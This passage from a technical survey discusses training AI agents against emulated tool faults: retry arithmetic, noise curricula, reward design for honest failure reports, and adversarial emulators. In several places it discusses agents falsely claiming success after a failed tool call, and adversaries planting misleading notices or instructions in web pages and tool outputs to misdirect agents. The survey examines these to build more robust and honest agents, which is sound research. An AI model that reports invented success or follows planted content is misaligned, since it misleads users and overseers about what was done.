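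An intended route may also not work, so it needs to be tested. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has an independent model attempt each new task through the same tools as the agent, and keeps only the tasks that model completes. With a language-model emulator, one successful run is not enough, because the emulator may invent an error on the next. If a scripted solution passes all eight of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Passing thirty out of thirty lowers that limit to about 10 percent.

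The fault also has to stay the same between the check and the training. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) includes instructions for adding faults to tool code, in which the task, the tool and a seed number determine where each fault occurs. The instructions also require the code to preserve the original result and forbid it from presenting a hard failure as a success. This last rule leaves the agent a clue that something failed, but it excludes the false success messages that real tools sometimes return.

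### The arithmetic of retries

Temporary faults can make a task impossible by bad luck. Suppose a call has failed, each retry succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent may retry $n$ times. Then

$$\Pr(\text{still blocked}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each retry succeeds with probability one half and the agent may retry three times, one task in eight stays blocked even if the agent does everything right. A task with three such faults stays blocked about a third of the time. The agent must be allowed seven retries to bring the risk from a single fault below 1 percent.

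If the emulator draws outcomes separately for each attempt, one of eight perfect attempts fails on average. When exactly one fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65, even though the agent did the same thing in the seven that succeeded. If all the attempts share one schedule, every attempt fails in one group out of eight on average, and that group provides no training signal.

A developer can avoid both problems by making the last permitted retry always succeed, though the agent may then learn that a third retry never fails. Varying the limit between tasks makes this harder to learn. The verifier can also accept an honest report whenever the fault outlasts the retries.

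### A test that blocked its own solution

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes a test in which two reasonable limits combined to block the intended solution. The agents work in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. In four of the tasks, they must create an issue, an entry in a project's list of problems, and write a report linked to it. In two of these, the report must contain the number GitLab gives the issue, so the agent can't write the report until the issue exists.

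The injected fault rejected the first three write requests with a "temporarily unavailable" error. A separate guard, meant to prevent endless repetition, allowed only three identical attempts. An agent that retried as intended was therefore rejected three times, and the guard then blocked its fourth attempt, which would have worked.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed all 12 clean runs and none of the 12 faulted ones. Gupta had tested the tasks with a scripted solution, but only without the fault. Gupta found the conflict by running the script with the fault, then allowed four attempts, and all eight scripted runs succeeded.

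After the correction, each model still passed all 12 clean runs and none of the 12 faulted ones. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped after two rejections in 11 faulted runs and after three in one, while Claude stopped after two in five and after three in seven. Neither made the fourth attempt, although every run had at least three model calls left. The zero scores count as failures to recover only after the correction. In training, an impossible task would need a new limit, while a possible task that no attempt solves would need an easier version, perhaps with one rejection instead of three.

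An agent could get past the same fault under the old limit in Gupta's other tasks, where the issue and the report don't depend on each other. The three rejections count across all writes, so an agent could use them up by trying both, without repeating either one too often. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the successful runs did this, and the four failed runs kept retrying the issue until the guard stopped them. A developer therefore has to run the scripted solution on every combination of task and fault. Even then, the script already contains the solution, so its success doesn't prove that an agent could have noticed the fault.

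Time limits can also prevent recovery. Every faulted run that Gemini 4 Argon finished ended at a safety stop, apparently because the run had reached the 60-second limit. In a follow-up with two tasks, the model solved neither faulted task within 60 seconds but solved one within 120.

Gupta also found that no agent could pass a screen that required 90 percent full success across the study's six conditions. One condition removes the agent's permission after its first write, so the agent can't finish. Even a perfect agent would therefore score only five-sixths, or 83 percent.

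### Training agents to retry, switch or stop

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls whether each task is recoverable during training. Code injects faults into existing customer-service tasks in one of three scenarios. In the first, the original tool still works, so retrying can succeed. In the second, the code blocks one tool for the whole task, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the third, the code blocks every route, so the agent should hand the case to a human.

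Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40 percent chance of a random fault, up to five per task and two in a row for any one tool. Without the limit of two, three calls in a row would all have faults 6.4 percent of the time. Training starts with tasks where retrying works, then gradually adds tasks that require a switch and tasks that are impossible, until these make up 45 percent and 25 percent of the total. An unfinished task still earns a reward of up to 0.3, in proportion to the required actions the agent completed. Without this partial credit, every attempt would have earned the same reward on 38 percent of the training tasks.

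During training, the agent's prompt also contains recovery statistics for each tool, a list of substitutes, and rules for retrying and stopping. The table gives the percentage of 402 new retail tasks that a 4-billion-parameter agent solved, with and without this recovery prompt at test time.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
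| Untrained, with recovery prompt | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with recovery prompt | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training improved recovery without reducing success on clean tasks, but the prompt helped more. The prompt's statistics were updated after every test task according to whether the agent had succeeded, an advantage that many deployed agents would lack. Without the prompt, the trained agent gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL. These results come from a single training run.

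This system doesn't score impossible tasks correctly. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave no reward for stopping, because such a reward could teach agents to stop too early. As a result, an agent that honestly hands over a task earns no more than one that makes the same calls and then falsely claims success. The grouping can make this worse, because each group mixes eight clean attempts with eight faulted ones. If five clean attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other eleven attempts earn 0, every correct handover in the impossible version of the task gets an advantage of −0.67. The share of tasks that the agent handed over rose from 23.7 to 33.3 percent once training included impossible tasks, but this figure doesn't distinguish correct handovers from premature ones.

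### Faults that never clear

Training only on recoverable faults would avoid these scoring problems but leave an agent with little reason to stop trying when a real service permanently shuts down, revokes access or drops a field. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could make agents retry excessively against real services.

Suppose a share $u$ of faults is permanent, and each retry clears any other fault with probability one half. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

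$$q_n = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,2^{-n}}$$

If $u$ is zero in training, $q_n$ stays at zero no matter how many retries fail, so the agent never gets evidence that it should stop. The table shows what changes when 20 percent of faults are permanent.

| Failed retries | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
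| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, an honest failure report earns 1 only if the fault is permanent, and each retry reduces the reward by 0.08. Another retry is worthwhile only if it has more than an 8 percent chance of working, so the agent should stop after five failures. This penalty alone would make the agent stop at the same point, but without a reward for the report, the agent would have no reason to report the failure honestly rather than invent a result. Permanent faults should also make up about the same share of emulated failures as of real ones, or the agent will learn to give up too soon or too late.

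The verifier needs information about whether the task was possible, because rewarding every report that a task can't be done would teach the agent to stop whenever a task looks hard. Luo and colleagues provide this information by building tasks in pairs. Both versions have the same request, but a change to the environment makes one impossible. A reviewing model checks that version for unintended ways to complete it, because an agent that found one would otherwise be penalized for succeeding. A pair counts as solved only if the agent completes the possible version and declines the impossible one, so an agent that always stops or never stops scores zero.

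Luo and colleagues used these pairs to improve the software around an agent, such as its prompts and control rules, without retraining the model. On 60 new pairs, correct stopping rose from 61.7 to 83.3 percent, and completion of the possible tasks rose from 68.3 to 76.7 percent. Reinforcement learning might not improve both.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that answer questions by searching. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reward for declining to answer is based on how often the model could answer the question before training, with a penalty subtracted that changes during training. Setting a minimum for the estimated success rate, such as 5 percent, is meant to keep the agent from giving up too early on hard questions. The developer of a tool emulator has better information, because they can tell from the record of the injected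 fault whether the task was possible.

The verifier also has to judge the agent's report. Kaynar and colleagues sort final answers into correct results, fabrications and honest failures, and two judge models agreed on 94 percent of a sample of 216 runs. However, Kaynar and colleagues count a run with no answer as an honest failure, and such a run shouldn't earn a reward. In a good report after the refused booking change, the agent tells Ana and Tom that the airline's system refused the change and that they are still booked for 12 March. The verifier can confirm the date in the state store. With this scoring, the seven honest reports in the earlier example earn 1 and the false claim earns 0, so their advantages become +0.38 and −2.65.

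## Fitting faults to the agent's observed weaknesses

A recoverable fault teaches an agent little if the agent already handles it. Suppose an agent recovers from nearly every timeout but adds up truncated lists as if they were complete. It needs more practice with truncated lists. A developer can find such weaknesses by running the agent on a set of tasks and measuring where it fails, then add a summary of the failures to the emulator's instructions. After the agent trains on the new faults, the developer tests it again, because its weaknesses may have changed.

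In symbols, round $n$ of this loop is

$$D_n = \text{run}(\pi_n, \Omega_n), \qquad z_n = \text{summarize}(D_n), \qquad \Omega_{n+1} = (\Omega_0, z_n)$$

In round $n$, the agent $\pi_n$ interacts with an emulator that has instructions $\Omega_n$, which produces the attempts $D_n$. The emulator's instructions for the next round combine the basic instructions $\Omega_0$ with the summary $z_n$. The emulator's weights stay the same, although developers can also train them.

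### Success rates, diagnoses and live history

The emulator can receive three signals about the agent, and each lets the developer fit something different.

| Signal | Example | What it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per fault type | the agent succeeds after 95% of timeouts and 40% of truncated lists | how often each fault occurs |
| Written diagnosis | the agent overlooks a row count at the end of a list | what the fault contains |
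| Live history | the agent has just chosen one of two search tools | where and when the fault occurs |

A developer can use the agent's success rate on each fault to set that fault's share of training. GRPO learns most from groups of attempts with mixed results, so the developer could weight each fault by $s_k(1-s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the success rate on fault $k$. This weight is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent also fails after every false success message, the weights are 0.05 for timeouts, 0.24 for truncated lists and 0 for false success messages. The agent would then need an easier version of the false success fault before more practice could help. But the success rate doesn't show why the agent fails, so the emulator keeps writing the same sort of truncated list.

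A written diagnosis of the agent's weaknesses can change the list of faults. For example, if the agent overlooks row counts at the end of a tool's output, the emulator can put them there more often.

The emulator's input already includes the history of the current attempt, so the emulator can fit a fault to what the agent has done so far. Zhu and colleagues do this with a program in the ToolMaze benchmark. When several tools can do the same job, the program assigns the fault to whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working. The agent can't avoid the fault by a lucky choice, but it still has an alternative.

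An emulator that reacts to the agent's choices can also teach it something false. Suppose the emulator makes a payment time out only when the agent leaves out an idempotency key. The agent would learn that keys prevent timeouts, when they actually prevent duplicate payments. The developer can avoid this by deciding whether the payment will time out before the agent decides whether to use a key.

### How NoisyAgent sets the difficulty

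NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues' training method, relies on success rates. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct adds the four kinds of tool noise: errors, cuts, misleading content and padding. It also makes the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded without changing the underlying task.

Training starts without any of this noise. The training program then measures how much each type of noise costs the agent on the same tasks:

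$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{clean}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{noisy})$$

When $\Delta$ falls below 0.05, the program makes that type of noise harder and applies it to more attempts, up to half of them. For tool noise, "harder" means more frequent. For example, if the agent succeeds in 60 percent of clean attempts, the difficulty rises if it succeeds in 57 percent of noisy ones, but stays the same if it succeeds in only 45 percent.

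A small gap can also mean that the agent fails at almost everything. An agent that solves 4 percent of clean tasks can't show a gap above 0.04, so the rule would treat it as robust. This could happen in practice, since the smaller of the two trained agents never solved more than 5 percent of the travel tasks in the final tests, even without noise. Dividing the gap by the clean success rate would avoid the problem.

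Chen and colleagues trained agents of 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them in six areas, including retail and food delivery. They compared NoisyAgent with the same reinforcement learning method (GSPO, a relative of GRPO) without noise. NoisyAgent scored 1.25 to 7.0 points higher on noisy tasks and 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on clean ones. Some of the same researchers helped build the benchmark that the noisy tasks come from. The table shows the percentage of delivery-task attempts in which the 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded after the researchers removed parts of the method.

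| Training | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, no scheduling | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Putting noise in every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on clean tasks. Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered far more than adapting the difficulty, which added 1.5 points on noisy tasks. The scores imply 100 tasks with four attempts each, so 1.5 points is six more successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance. These results are therefore better evidence for exposing an agent to noise than for fitting the noise to the agent.

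They also don't isolate the effect of tool faults, because both the training and the tests included difficult users. Some of the gain may come from the agent coping better with vague requests.

The agent trained in NoisyAgent succeeded on 23 noisy retail tasks that the untrained model failed. The transcripts show that in 78 percent of these, the untrained model collected all the information it needed but never made the decisive tool call, a weakness that the success rates don't reveal. In one case, the user confirmed that they wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, but the model started recommending desk lamps instead of processing the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have corrected this weakness, since the untrained model had received none.

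### Scoring clean and faulted attempts separately

Chen and colleagues compare each attempt only with others under the same conditions. Suppose half the attempts at a task contain a fault, and the agent succeeds in 80 percent of those without a fault and 20 percent of those with one. If the training program pools all the attempts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If it scores the two groups separately, the means are 0.8 and 0.2, and both standard deviations are 0.4.

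| Attempt | Advantage, pooled | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.5 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −2 |
| Faulted success | +1 | +2 |
| Faulted failure | −1 | −0.5 |

Separate scoring doubles the advantage of a faulted success, but this overstates how much more the agent learns from it. What the agent learns depends on the difference between success and failure under the same conditions, which grows only from 2 to 2.5. The rest of the increase comes from removing a penalty. Pooled scoring gives faulted attempts an average advantage of −0.6 and clean attempts an average of +0.6. Because these offsets apply to good and bad choices alike, they roughly cancel out over many attempts. In a small group, however, the penalty can discourage sensible actions that happened to occur in faulted attempts.

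Separate scoring needs enough attempts in each half. At a 20 percent success rate, four faulted attempts all fail 41 percent of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts, this happens only 3 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't test separate scoring alone. Their run with noise in every attempt had no clean group to score, so it removed both the mixing of clean and noisy attempts and the separate scoring.

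### Two related curricula

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar noise curriculum for a much larger model (560 billion parameters). Several of the NoisyAgent researchers also work at Meituan, so the two results aren't independent. Training starts with mild noise and adds harder and more varied noise as the model's success rate with noise gets closer to its success rate without it. The noise again affects both users and tools, and the tasks stay solvable. The table gives average scores in percent.

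| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with noise raised scores on the noisy tests by 7.2 and 4.9 points and didn't lower them on the clean tests. But the trained model still scored 21 points lower on τ²-Bench with noise than without it. Meituan doesn't report a run with noise of fixed difficulty, so the table doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

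Tang and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model simulates the whole environment, adjust the difficulty of tasks instead of faults. They use a single difficulty level from 1 to 100, which rises by 3 when a batch's average reward (on a scale from −1 to 1) exceeds 0.5 and falls by 3 when it drops below 0. The level sets the number of tools and expected calls, the length of the conversation, the detail in the agent's prompt, the user's expertise and clarity, and the strictness of the verifier. To keep the tasks varied, the program randomly picks some of these settings within the current level for about half the tasks.

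On a test of multi-turn tool use, the agent scored 39.9 percent before training, 46.4 percent after training with this curriculum, and 41.5 percent after training at the highest level throughout. Fixing only the number of tools at its maximum gave 27.4 percent, much worse than fixing everything. This gap is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between runs. The level reached its maximum about halfway through training, after which the curriculum had nothing left to adjust.

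A developer could add a fault rate to this level, but average reward falls for many reasons, so a drop wouldn't show whether faults were responsible. The gap in NoisyAgent is better for detecting the effect of faults because it is measured on the same tasks with and without noise.

All three curricula mainly adapt the amount or difficulty of what the agent encounters. LongCat's also widens the range of noise, but none involves finding out why a particular agent fails and writing a fault to match.

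### From a diagnosis to a new environment

In *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts, writes a diagnosis, and writes a wrapper to match. The wrapper is a layer of code around an existing environment that can change the starting state, what the agent sees and what its actions do. The agent then makes fresh attempts, and the system rejects or revises the wrapper if these show that the task has become impossible or is still too easy. The wrapper can also make the task easier when the agent is struggling.

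One wrapper cuts a room description off after two sentences, so the agent has to explore to learn the rest, as it would after a truncated tool response. The wrapper doesn't change the underlying environment, so the original verifier can still score the attempt. Agents trained in wrapped environments scored up to 9.0 points higher on new tasks when they learned written skills, and up to 6.5 points higher with reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues designed the wrappers to adjust tasks in general, so these gains don't measure how well agents handle faults.

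In *Agent-World*, a diagnosis agent reads the tool logs, the verifier's feedback and error statistics, then ranks the environments where the agent is weakest and writes guidelines for generating new tasks in each. Over two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter agent's score on database tasks rose from 29.5 to 36.3 and then 38.1 percent. It isn't clear how much the diagnosis contributed, because there was no comparison run with the same number of untargeted tasks.

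*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for agents that search for objects in simulated houses. One agent struggled when the object was hard to see, and two others struggled when the object was out of sight for most of the route. The researchers built houses that presented each agent's main difficulty more often. They compared these with the same number of random cases, and with the same number of cases chosen only because the agent tended to fail them. The agents were trained, except for Gemini, which received a worked example in its prompt instead. The table gives the percentage of searches that succeeded.

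| Agent | Before | Random cases | Hard cases | Targeted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 |

Targeting weaknesses helped all three agents more than difficulty alone did, though the margin was only about nine searches in 655 for Uni-NaVid and six in 300 for Gemini. The researchers also filtered for difficulty, keeping only the cases that the agent solved two or three times in five. For DD-PPO, the 668 houses that passed this filter worked slightly better than all 4,215 that matched the weakness.

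None of these systems gives a written diagnosis to a language model that emulates tools. Adding this would be a small step, in which the developer turns a diagnosis such as "overlooks row counts at the end" into a fault instruction such as "return half the rows and put the true count in the last line".

### Wrong diagnoses

A single failed attempt usually has several possible explanations, and the agent needs different practice for each. For example, an agent that charges a customer twice after a timeout may not have checked the list of charges, may have checked before the first charge appeared, or may have overlooked the charge in a long list.

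*RESKILL* (2026), which repairs the written skills that agents reuse, has a language model list competing explanations of a failure and propose repairs. It then tests repairs in the environment and updates its choice based on the results. A tool emulator makes similar experiments easy. The developer can repeat the billing task with the charge immediately visible, and again with a short list. If the double charges stop in the first case, the agent was probably checking too early.

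*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) protects against wrong diagnoses by comparing failed attempts with successful ones. A language model marks which skills each attempt needed and which it lacked. The system keeps a skill only if its absence accounts for at least 10 percent of the failures and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. In ten repetitions, the analysis identified the same three missing skills every time and a fourth eight times.

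A model can misread the same transcripts in the same way ten times, so a consistent diagnosis can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues test diagnoses more objectively by having their language model express each suspected weakness as a short program, such as one that computes how much of the route lies out of sight of the object. They run the program on every recorded attempt and keep the weakness only if success differs enough between attempts with low and high values. A weakness that passes may still be a side effect rather than a cause, but a developer can check by varying the suspected cause on its own.

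### Small samples

An agent can appear weak at one kind of fault purely by chance. Suppose an agent handles eight kinds of fault equally well, succeeding half the time, and the developer tests each kind 20 times. On average, the lowest of the eight success rates will be about 34 percent. If the developer trains the agent on that kind and tests it again, the rate will probably return to about 50 percent even if the training did nothing. The developer should therefore confirm a weakness on new attempts before building faults around it.

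Chance also affects whether a measured gap crosses a threshold like NoisyAgent's. Chen and colleagues give two batch sizes, and the smaller has 16 tasks with 32 attempts each. With half the attempts noisy, the standard error of the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts could be as high as 4.4 percentage points. If the four kinds of tool fault shared the noisy half equally, the standard error for each kind could reach 7 points. At that standard error, a fault that lowers success by 12 points would appear to lower it by less than 5 in about one batch in six.

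Chen and colleagues describe only increases in difficulty. Without decreases, a single lucky batch can raise the level permanently. If the program checked the gap in ten separate batches, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 83 percent. Averaging over several batches would help, and so would letting the difficulty fall again, as Tang and colleagues do.

An average across task types can also hide a weakness in one of them. After training, the smaller agent in NoisyAgent lost 11.2 points to noise on retail tasks but only 0.75 on delivery tasks.

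### Forgetting earlier faults

An agent can lose a skill when training moves on to something else. If the emulator stops producing timeouts once the agent handles them, the agent may gradually stop waiting before it retries. A developer can reserve part of the training for every fault:

$$q_k = \frac{\epsilon}{K} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of fault $k$ among faulted attempts, $K$ is the number of faults, $w_k$ is the weight based on the agent's success rate, and $\epsilon$ is the reserved part. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and the three faults from the earlier example, truncated lists make up 68 percent of faulted attempts, timeouts 22 percent and false success messages 10 percent. *Agent-Reflex* balances kinds of error evenly, which is simpler but does not adjust for what the agent has already learned.

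Kang and colleagues instead avoid the problem by training a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each missing skill and leaving the original model unchanged. Training on one skill therefore can't overwrite another. Another small component learns which adapter to use for each piece of text. With four adapters, their agent's score on customer-service tasks rose from 32.9 to 48.2 percent, compared with 37.8 percent after ordinary GRPO training on the benchmark's own tasks.

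New weaknesses can also appear as old ones fade. After the first round in the navigation study, Gemini's main weakness changed from routes where the object was out of sight to objects in remote rooms, while the other two agents' main weaknesses stayed the same. A fixed set of test tasks that covers every fault and is kept out of training would reveal both new weaknesses and forgotten skills.

### Emulator errors that look like agent weaknesses

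An agent can fail because the emulator or the verifier made a mistake. Tang and colleagues had a stronger model rate 100 sessions in their simulated environment, and the tool responses scored 3.77 out of 5, the lowest of the six ratings. In a separate test with 410 cases, 28 percent of the cases their verifier accepted were wrong, and it rejected 7 percent of the correct ones.

Comparing clean and faulted attempts removes much of the error caused by the emulator's own mistakes. Suppose the agent would succeed in 80 percent of clean attempts and 50 percent of faulted ones, but the emulator accidentally ruins a tenth of all attempts. The measured success rates fall to 72 and 45 percent, but the gap between them only shrinks from 30 to 27 points.

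A diagnosis based on transcripts has no such protection. If the emulator rejects valid bookings, nearly all the affected attempts fail, so even a comparison with successful attempts will suggest that the agent handles rejections badly. The developer may then instruct the emulator to reject more bookings, which produces more failures and seems to confirm the diagnosis. The developer can prevent this by replaying the rejected calls that were not planned faults on the real tool or a coded copy. If the booking goes through there, the developer should correct the emulator and leave that attempt out of the diagnosis.

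## Prompted and trained adversarial emulators compared

A developer can make an emulator adversarial by diagnosing the agent's weaknesses and rewriting the emulator's instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged, or by training the emulator, which updates its weights according to how the agent performs. Suppose the agent is changing a booking for two passengers, Ana and Tom Reis. A prompted emulator gets an instruction such as "make the agent overlook something" and relies on what the model has already learned about software and its failures. A trained emulator generates many responses, and training raises the probability of those that cause the agent to fail. It may start leaving out the second passenger because that made the agent fail before, even if nobody mentioned missing rows.

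Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on ordinary tool faults such as timeouts and truncated lists. *Agent-Reflex* injects its logged errors at random, and Chen and colleagues raise the difficulty on a schedule. Zhang and colleagues trained the error simulator in Fission-GRPO to imitate error messages, but didn't reward it when the agent failed.

The best evidence comes from work on malicious content, which is text that an attacker plants to misdirect an agent, and it applies only partly to faults. An agent should nearly always ignore a planted instruction and finish its task, whereas a fault may call for a retry, another tool or an honest report. Real attackers also look for weak spots, so an agent will often meet the attacks it handles worst. But how often a billing service times out doesn't depend on how well the agent handles timeouts. An emulator that searches for the agent's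 worst fault may therefore devote most of the training to a fault that rarely happens.

### Three rewards for the emulator

A trained emulator's behavior depends on its reward. Suppose the agent changes the booking in 80 percent of clean attempts, and the verifier counts only a changed booking as success. The table lists the reward for each of four faults under three reward functions, using invented success rates $p$.

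| Fault | Agent's success rate | Agent failure | Closeness to one half | Failure within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One timeout, then normal service | 76% | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Second passenger missing, total unchanged | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Garbled text that no airline would send | 30% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Every call refused | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |

The failure reward is $1-p$, and the closeness reward is $\exp(-10(p-0.5)^2)$. The last column gives the share of clean successes that the fault turns into failures, or 0 if the fault is unrealistic or makes the task impossible.

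Rewarding the adversary only for the agent's failure favors the refusals, just as it led the hopping robot's adversary to make hopping impossible. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this reward but gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's rewards vary when updating both models.

Rewarding the emulator for keeping the agent's success rate close to one half favors the missing-passenger fault. But garbled text still earns 0.67, because this reward doesn't measure realism. The emulator can also bring the success rate to one half without teaching the agent anything. If it refuses every call in three of eight attempts, chosen at random, the agent's success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, and the agent can do nothing about it. Using the same fault schedule for all eight attempts prevents this.

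*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) limits the failure reward by giving OpenAI's trained attacker a reward of 0 when programs or a judge model find its attack invalid, for example because it breaks a tool's response format. When the attacker replaces an image that the agent needs, it also has to preserve the facts needed for the original task.

Another limit keeps the emulator close to a reference model:

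$$R = R_{\text{fail}} - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\Phi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term measures how far the emulator's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. *PROWL* (2026) applies this kind of penalty to an adversary trained to find actions whose results a video model predicts badly. With the weakest penalty, the adversary ended up swinging the camera about twice as fast as in the other runs, which produced visual artifacts instead of useful training examples. For a tool emulator, the reference should be a model that already imitates logged errors, because a general-purpose reference would keep the text fluent but wouldn't make it resemble a real service's output.

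### Why half success gives the largest updates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, provide the mathematics behind the closeness reward. Their simulator generates tasks for an agent, not faults. After the agent has attempted a batch of $n$ task variations and solved $k$ of them, the simulator earns

$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\big(-\beta(\hat{p} - \alpha)^2\big), \qquad \hat{p} = k/n$$

The reward follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when the agent solves half the tasks (the target $\alpha = 0.5$), and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls on either side.

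The reason for choosing one half comes from the size of the agent's updates. Let $r$ be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the chance of success. A simple form of reinforcement learning subtracts the expected reward $p$ and changes the agent's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$g = (r - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the attempt $a$ more likely. A success occurs with probability $p$ and gives $(r-p)^2$ the value $(1-p)^2$, and a failure occurs with probability $1-p$ and gives it the value $p^2$. On average,

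$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

Guo and colleagues assume that the average squared length of the second factor stays between two fixed bounds after both successes and failures. The expected squared size of the update then lies between two constant multiples of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of success. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds a tenth of the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.

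The result concerns only the size of the updates, which can be large without being useful. The random refusals described above also maximize $p(1-p)$, but the updates they cause are only noise.

GRPO weakens the effect too, because it divides advantages by each group's standard deviation. The squared advantages in any group with mixed results average exactly 1, whatever the success rate, so $p$ affects only the chance that the results are mixed. With eight attempts, this chance is 99 percent at a success rate of one half and 57 percent at one tenth. A fault with a 10 percent success rate therefore gives about 57 percent as much signal as one at 50 percent, compared with 36 percent under the $p(1-p)$ formula. A target of one half is still sensible, but missing it loses less signal than the formula suggests.

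### How many attempts the emulator's reward needs

The simulator sees only the measured success rate $\hat{p}$, which can be far from the true one. Guo and colleagues bound the chance that two kinds of task end up in the wrong order. If their true success rates are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ away from the target, with $\Delta_1$ smaller, and the agent attempts each kind at least $n$ times, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) \le 4\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)^2\, n\Big)$$

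The order can be wrong only if at least one measured rate is off by more than a third of the difference $\Delta_2-\Delta_1$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. Applying it to each rate and adding the two bounds gives the formula.

If the agent succeeds half the time with one fault and 80 percent of the time with another, the difference in distance is 0.3 and the bound is $4e^{-0.02n}$. The bound falls below 5 percent when $n$ exceeds $\ln(80)/0.02$, or about 219 attempts per fault. With fewer than 70 attempts per fault, it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

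The bound is very conservative, though. With eight attempts at each fault, an exact calculation for these two success rates gives a 27 percent chance of a wrong order or a tie. About two dozen attempts at each fault bring that chance below 5 percent. A group of eight is therefore too small to rank two faults reliably, but a developer doesn't need hundreds of attempts when the faults differ this much.

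### GenEnv against an untrained simulator

Guo and colleagues started the agent and the simulator from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the simulator on its own tasks, giving more weight to those that had earned a higher reward. The agent solved 13.8 percent of the simulated tasks at first and between 40 and 60 percent for most of training. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6 percent.

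To measure the value of updating the simulator, they also trained an agent with a simulator that wrote new tasks every round but was never updated. The agent trained with the updated simulator did 12.3 percent better. It reached a validation score of 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote before training began. The Gemini set contained about 3.3 times as much synthetic data.

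Training improved a small simulator, but a strong model came close to matching it without adapting to the agent. Guo and colleagues didn't have Gemini write new tasks as the agent improved, so their results don't show whether a strong prompted model could match a trained one.

### An adversary inside a simulated web

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary against a 4-billion-parameter agent that fills in web forms. A frozen language model predicts each page, much as a tool emulator writes each response. The adversary can instruct this model to insert one misleading notice per attempt. The model tends to soften or drop implausible requests, which limits the adversary to notices a real page could contain.

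Training has two stages. A task-writing model first earns rewards for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Hashmi and colleagues then freeze the task writer and train the adversary with a reward for turning successes into failures. They save several clean attempts, replay each up to a chosen step, add the notice and let the agent continue. Slightly simplified, the reward is

$$R_A = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_i c_i} - \text{penalty for repetition}$$

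Here $c_i$ is 1 if clean attempt $i$ succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if the replay failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the notice appeared. The adversary gets no reward for tasks that the agent would always fail.

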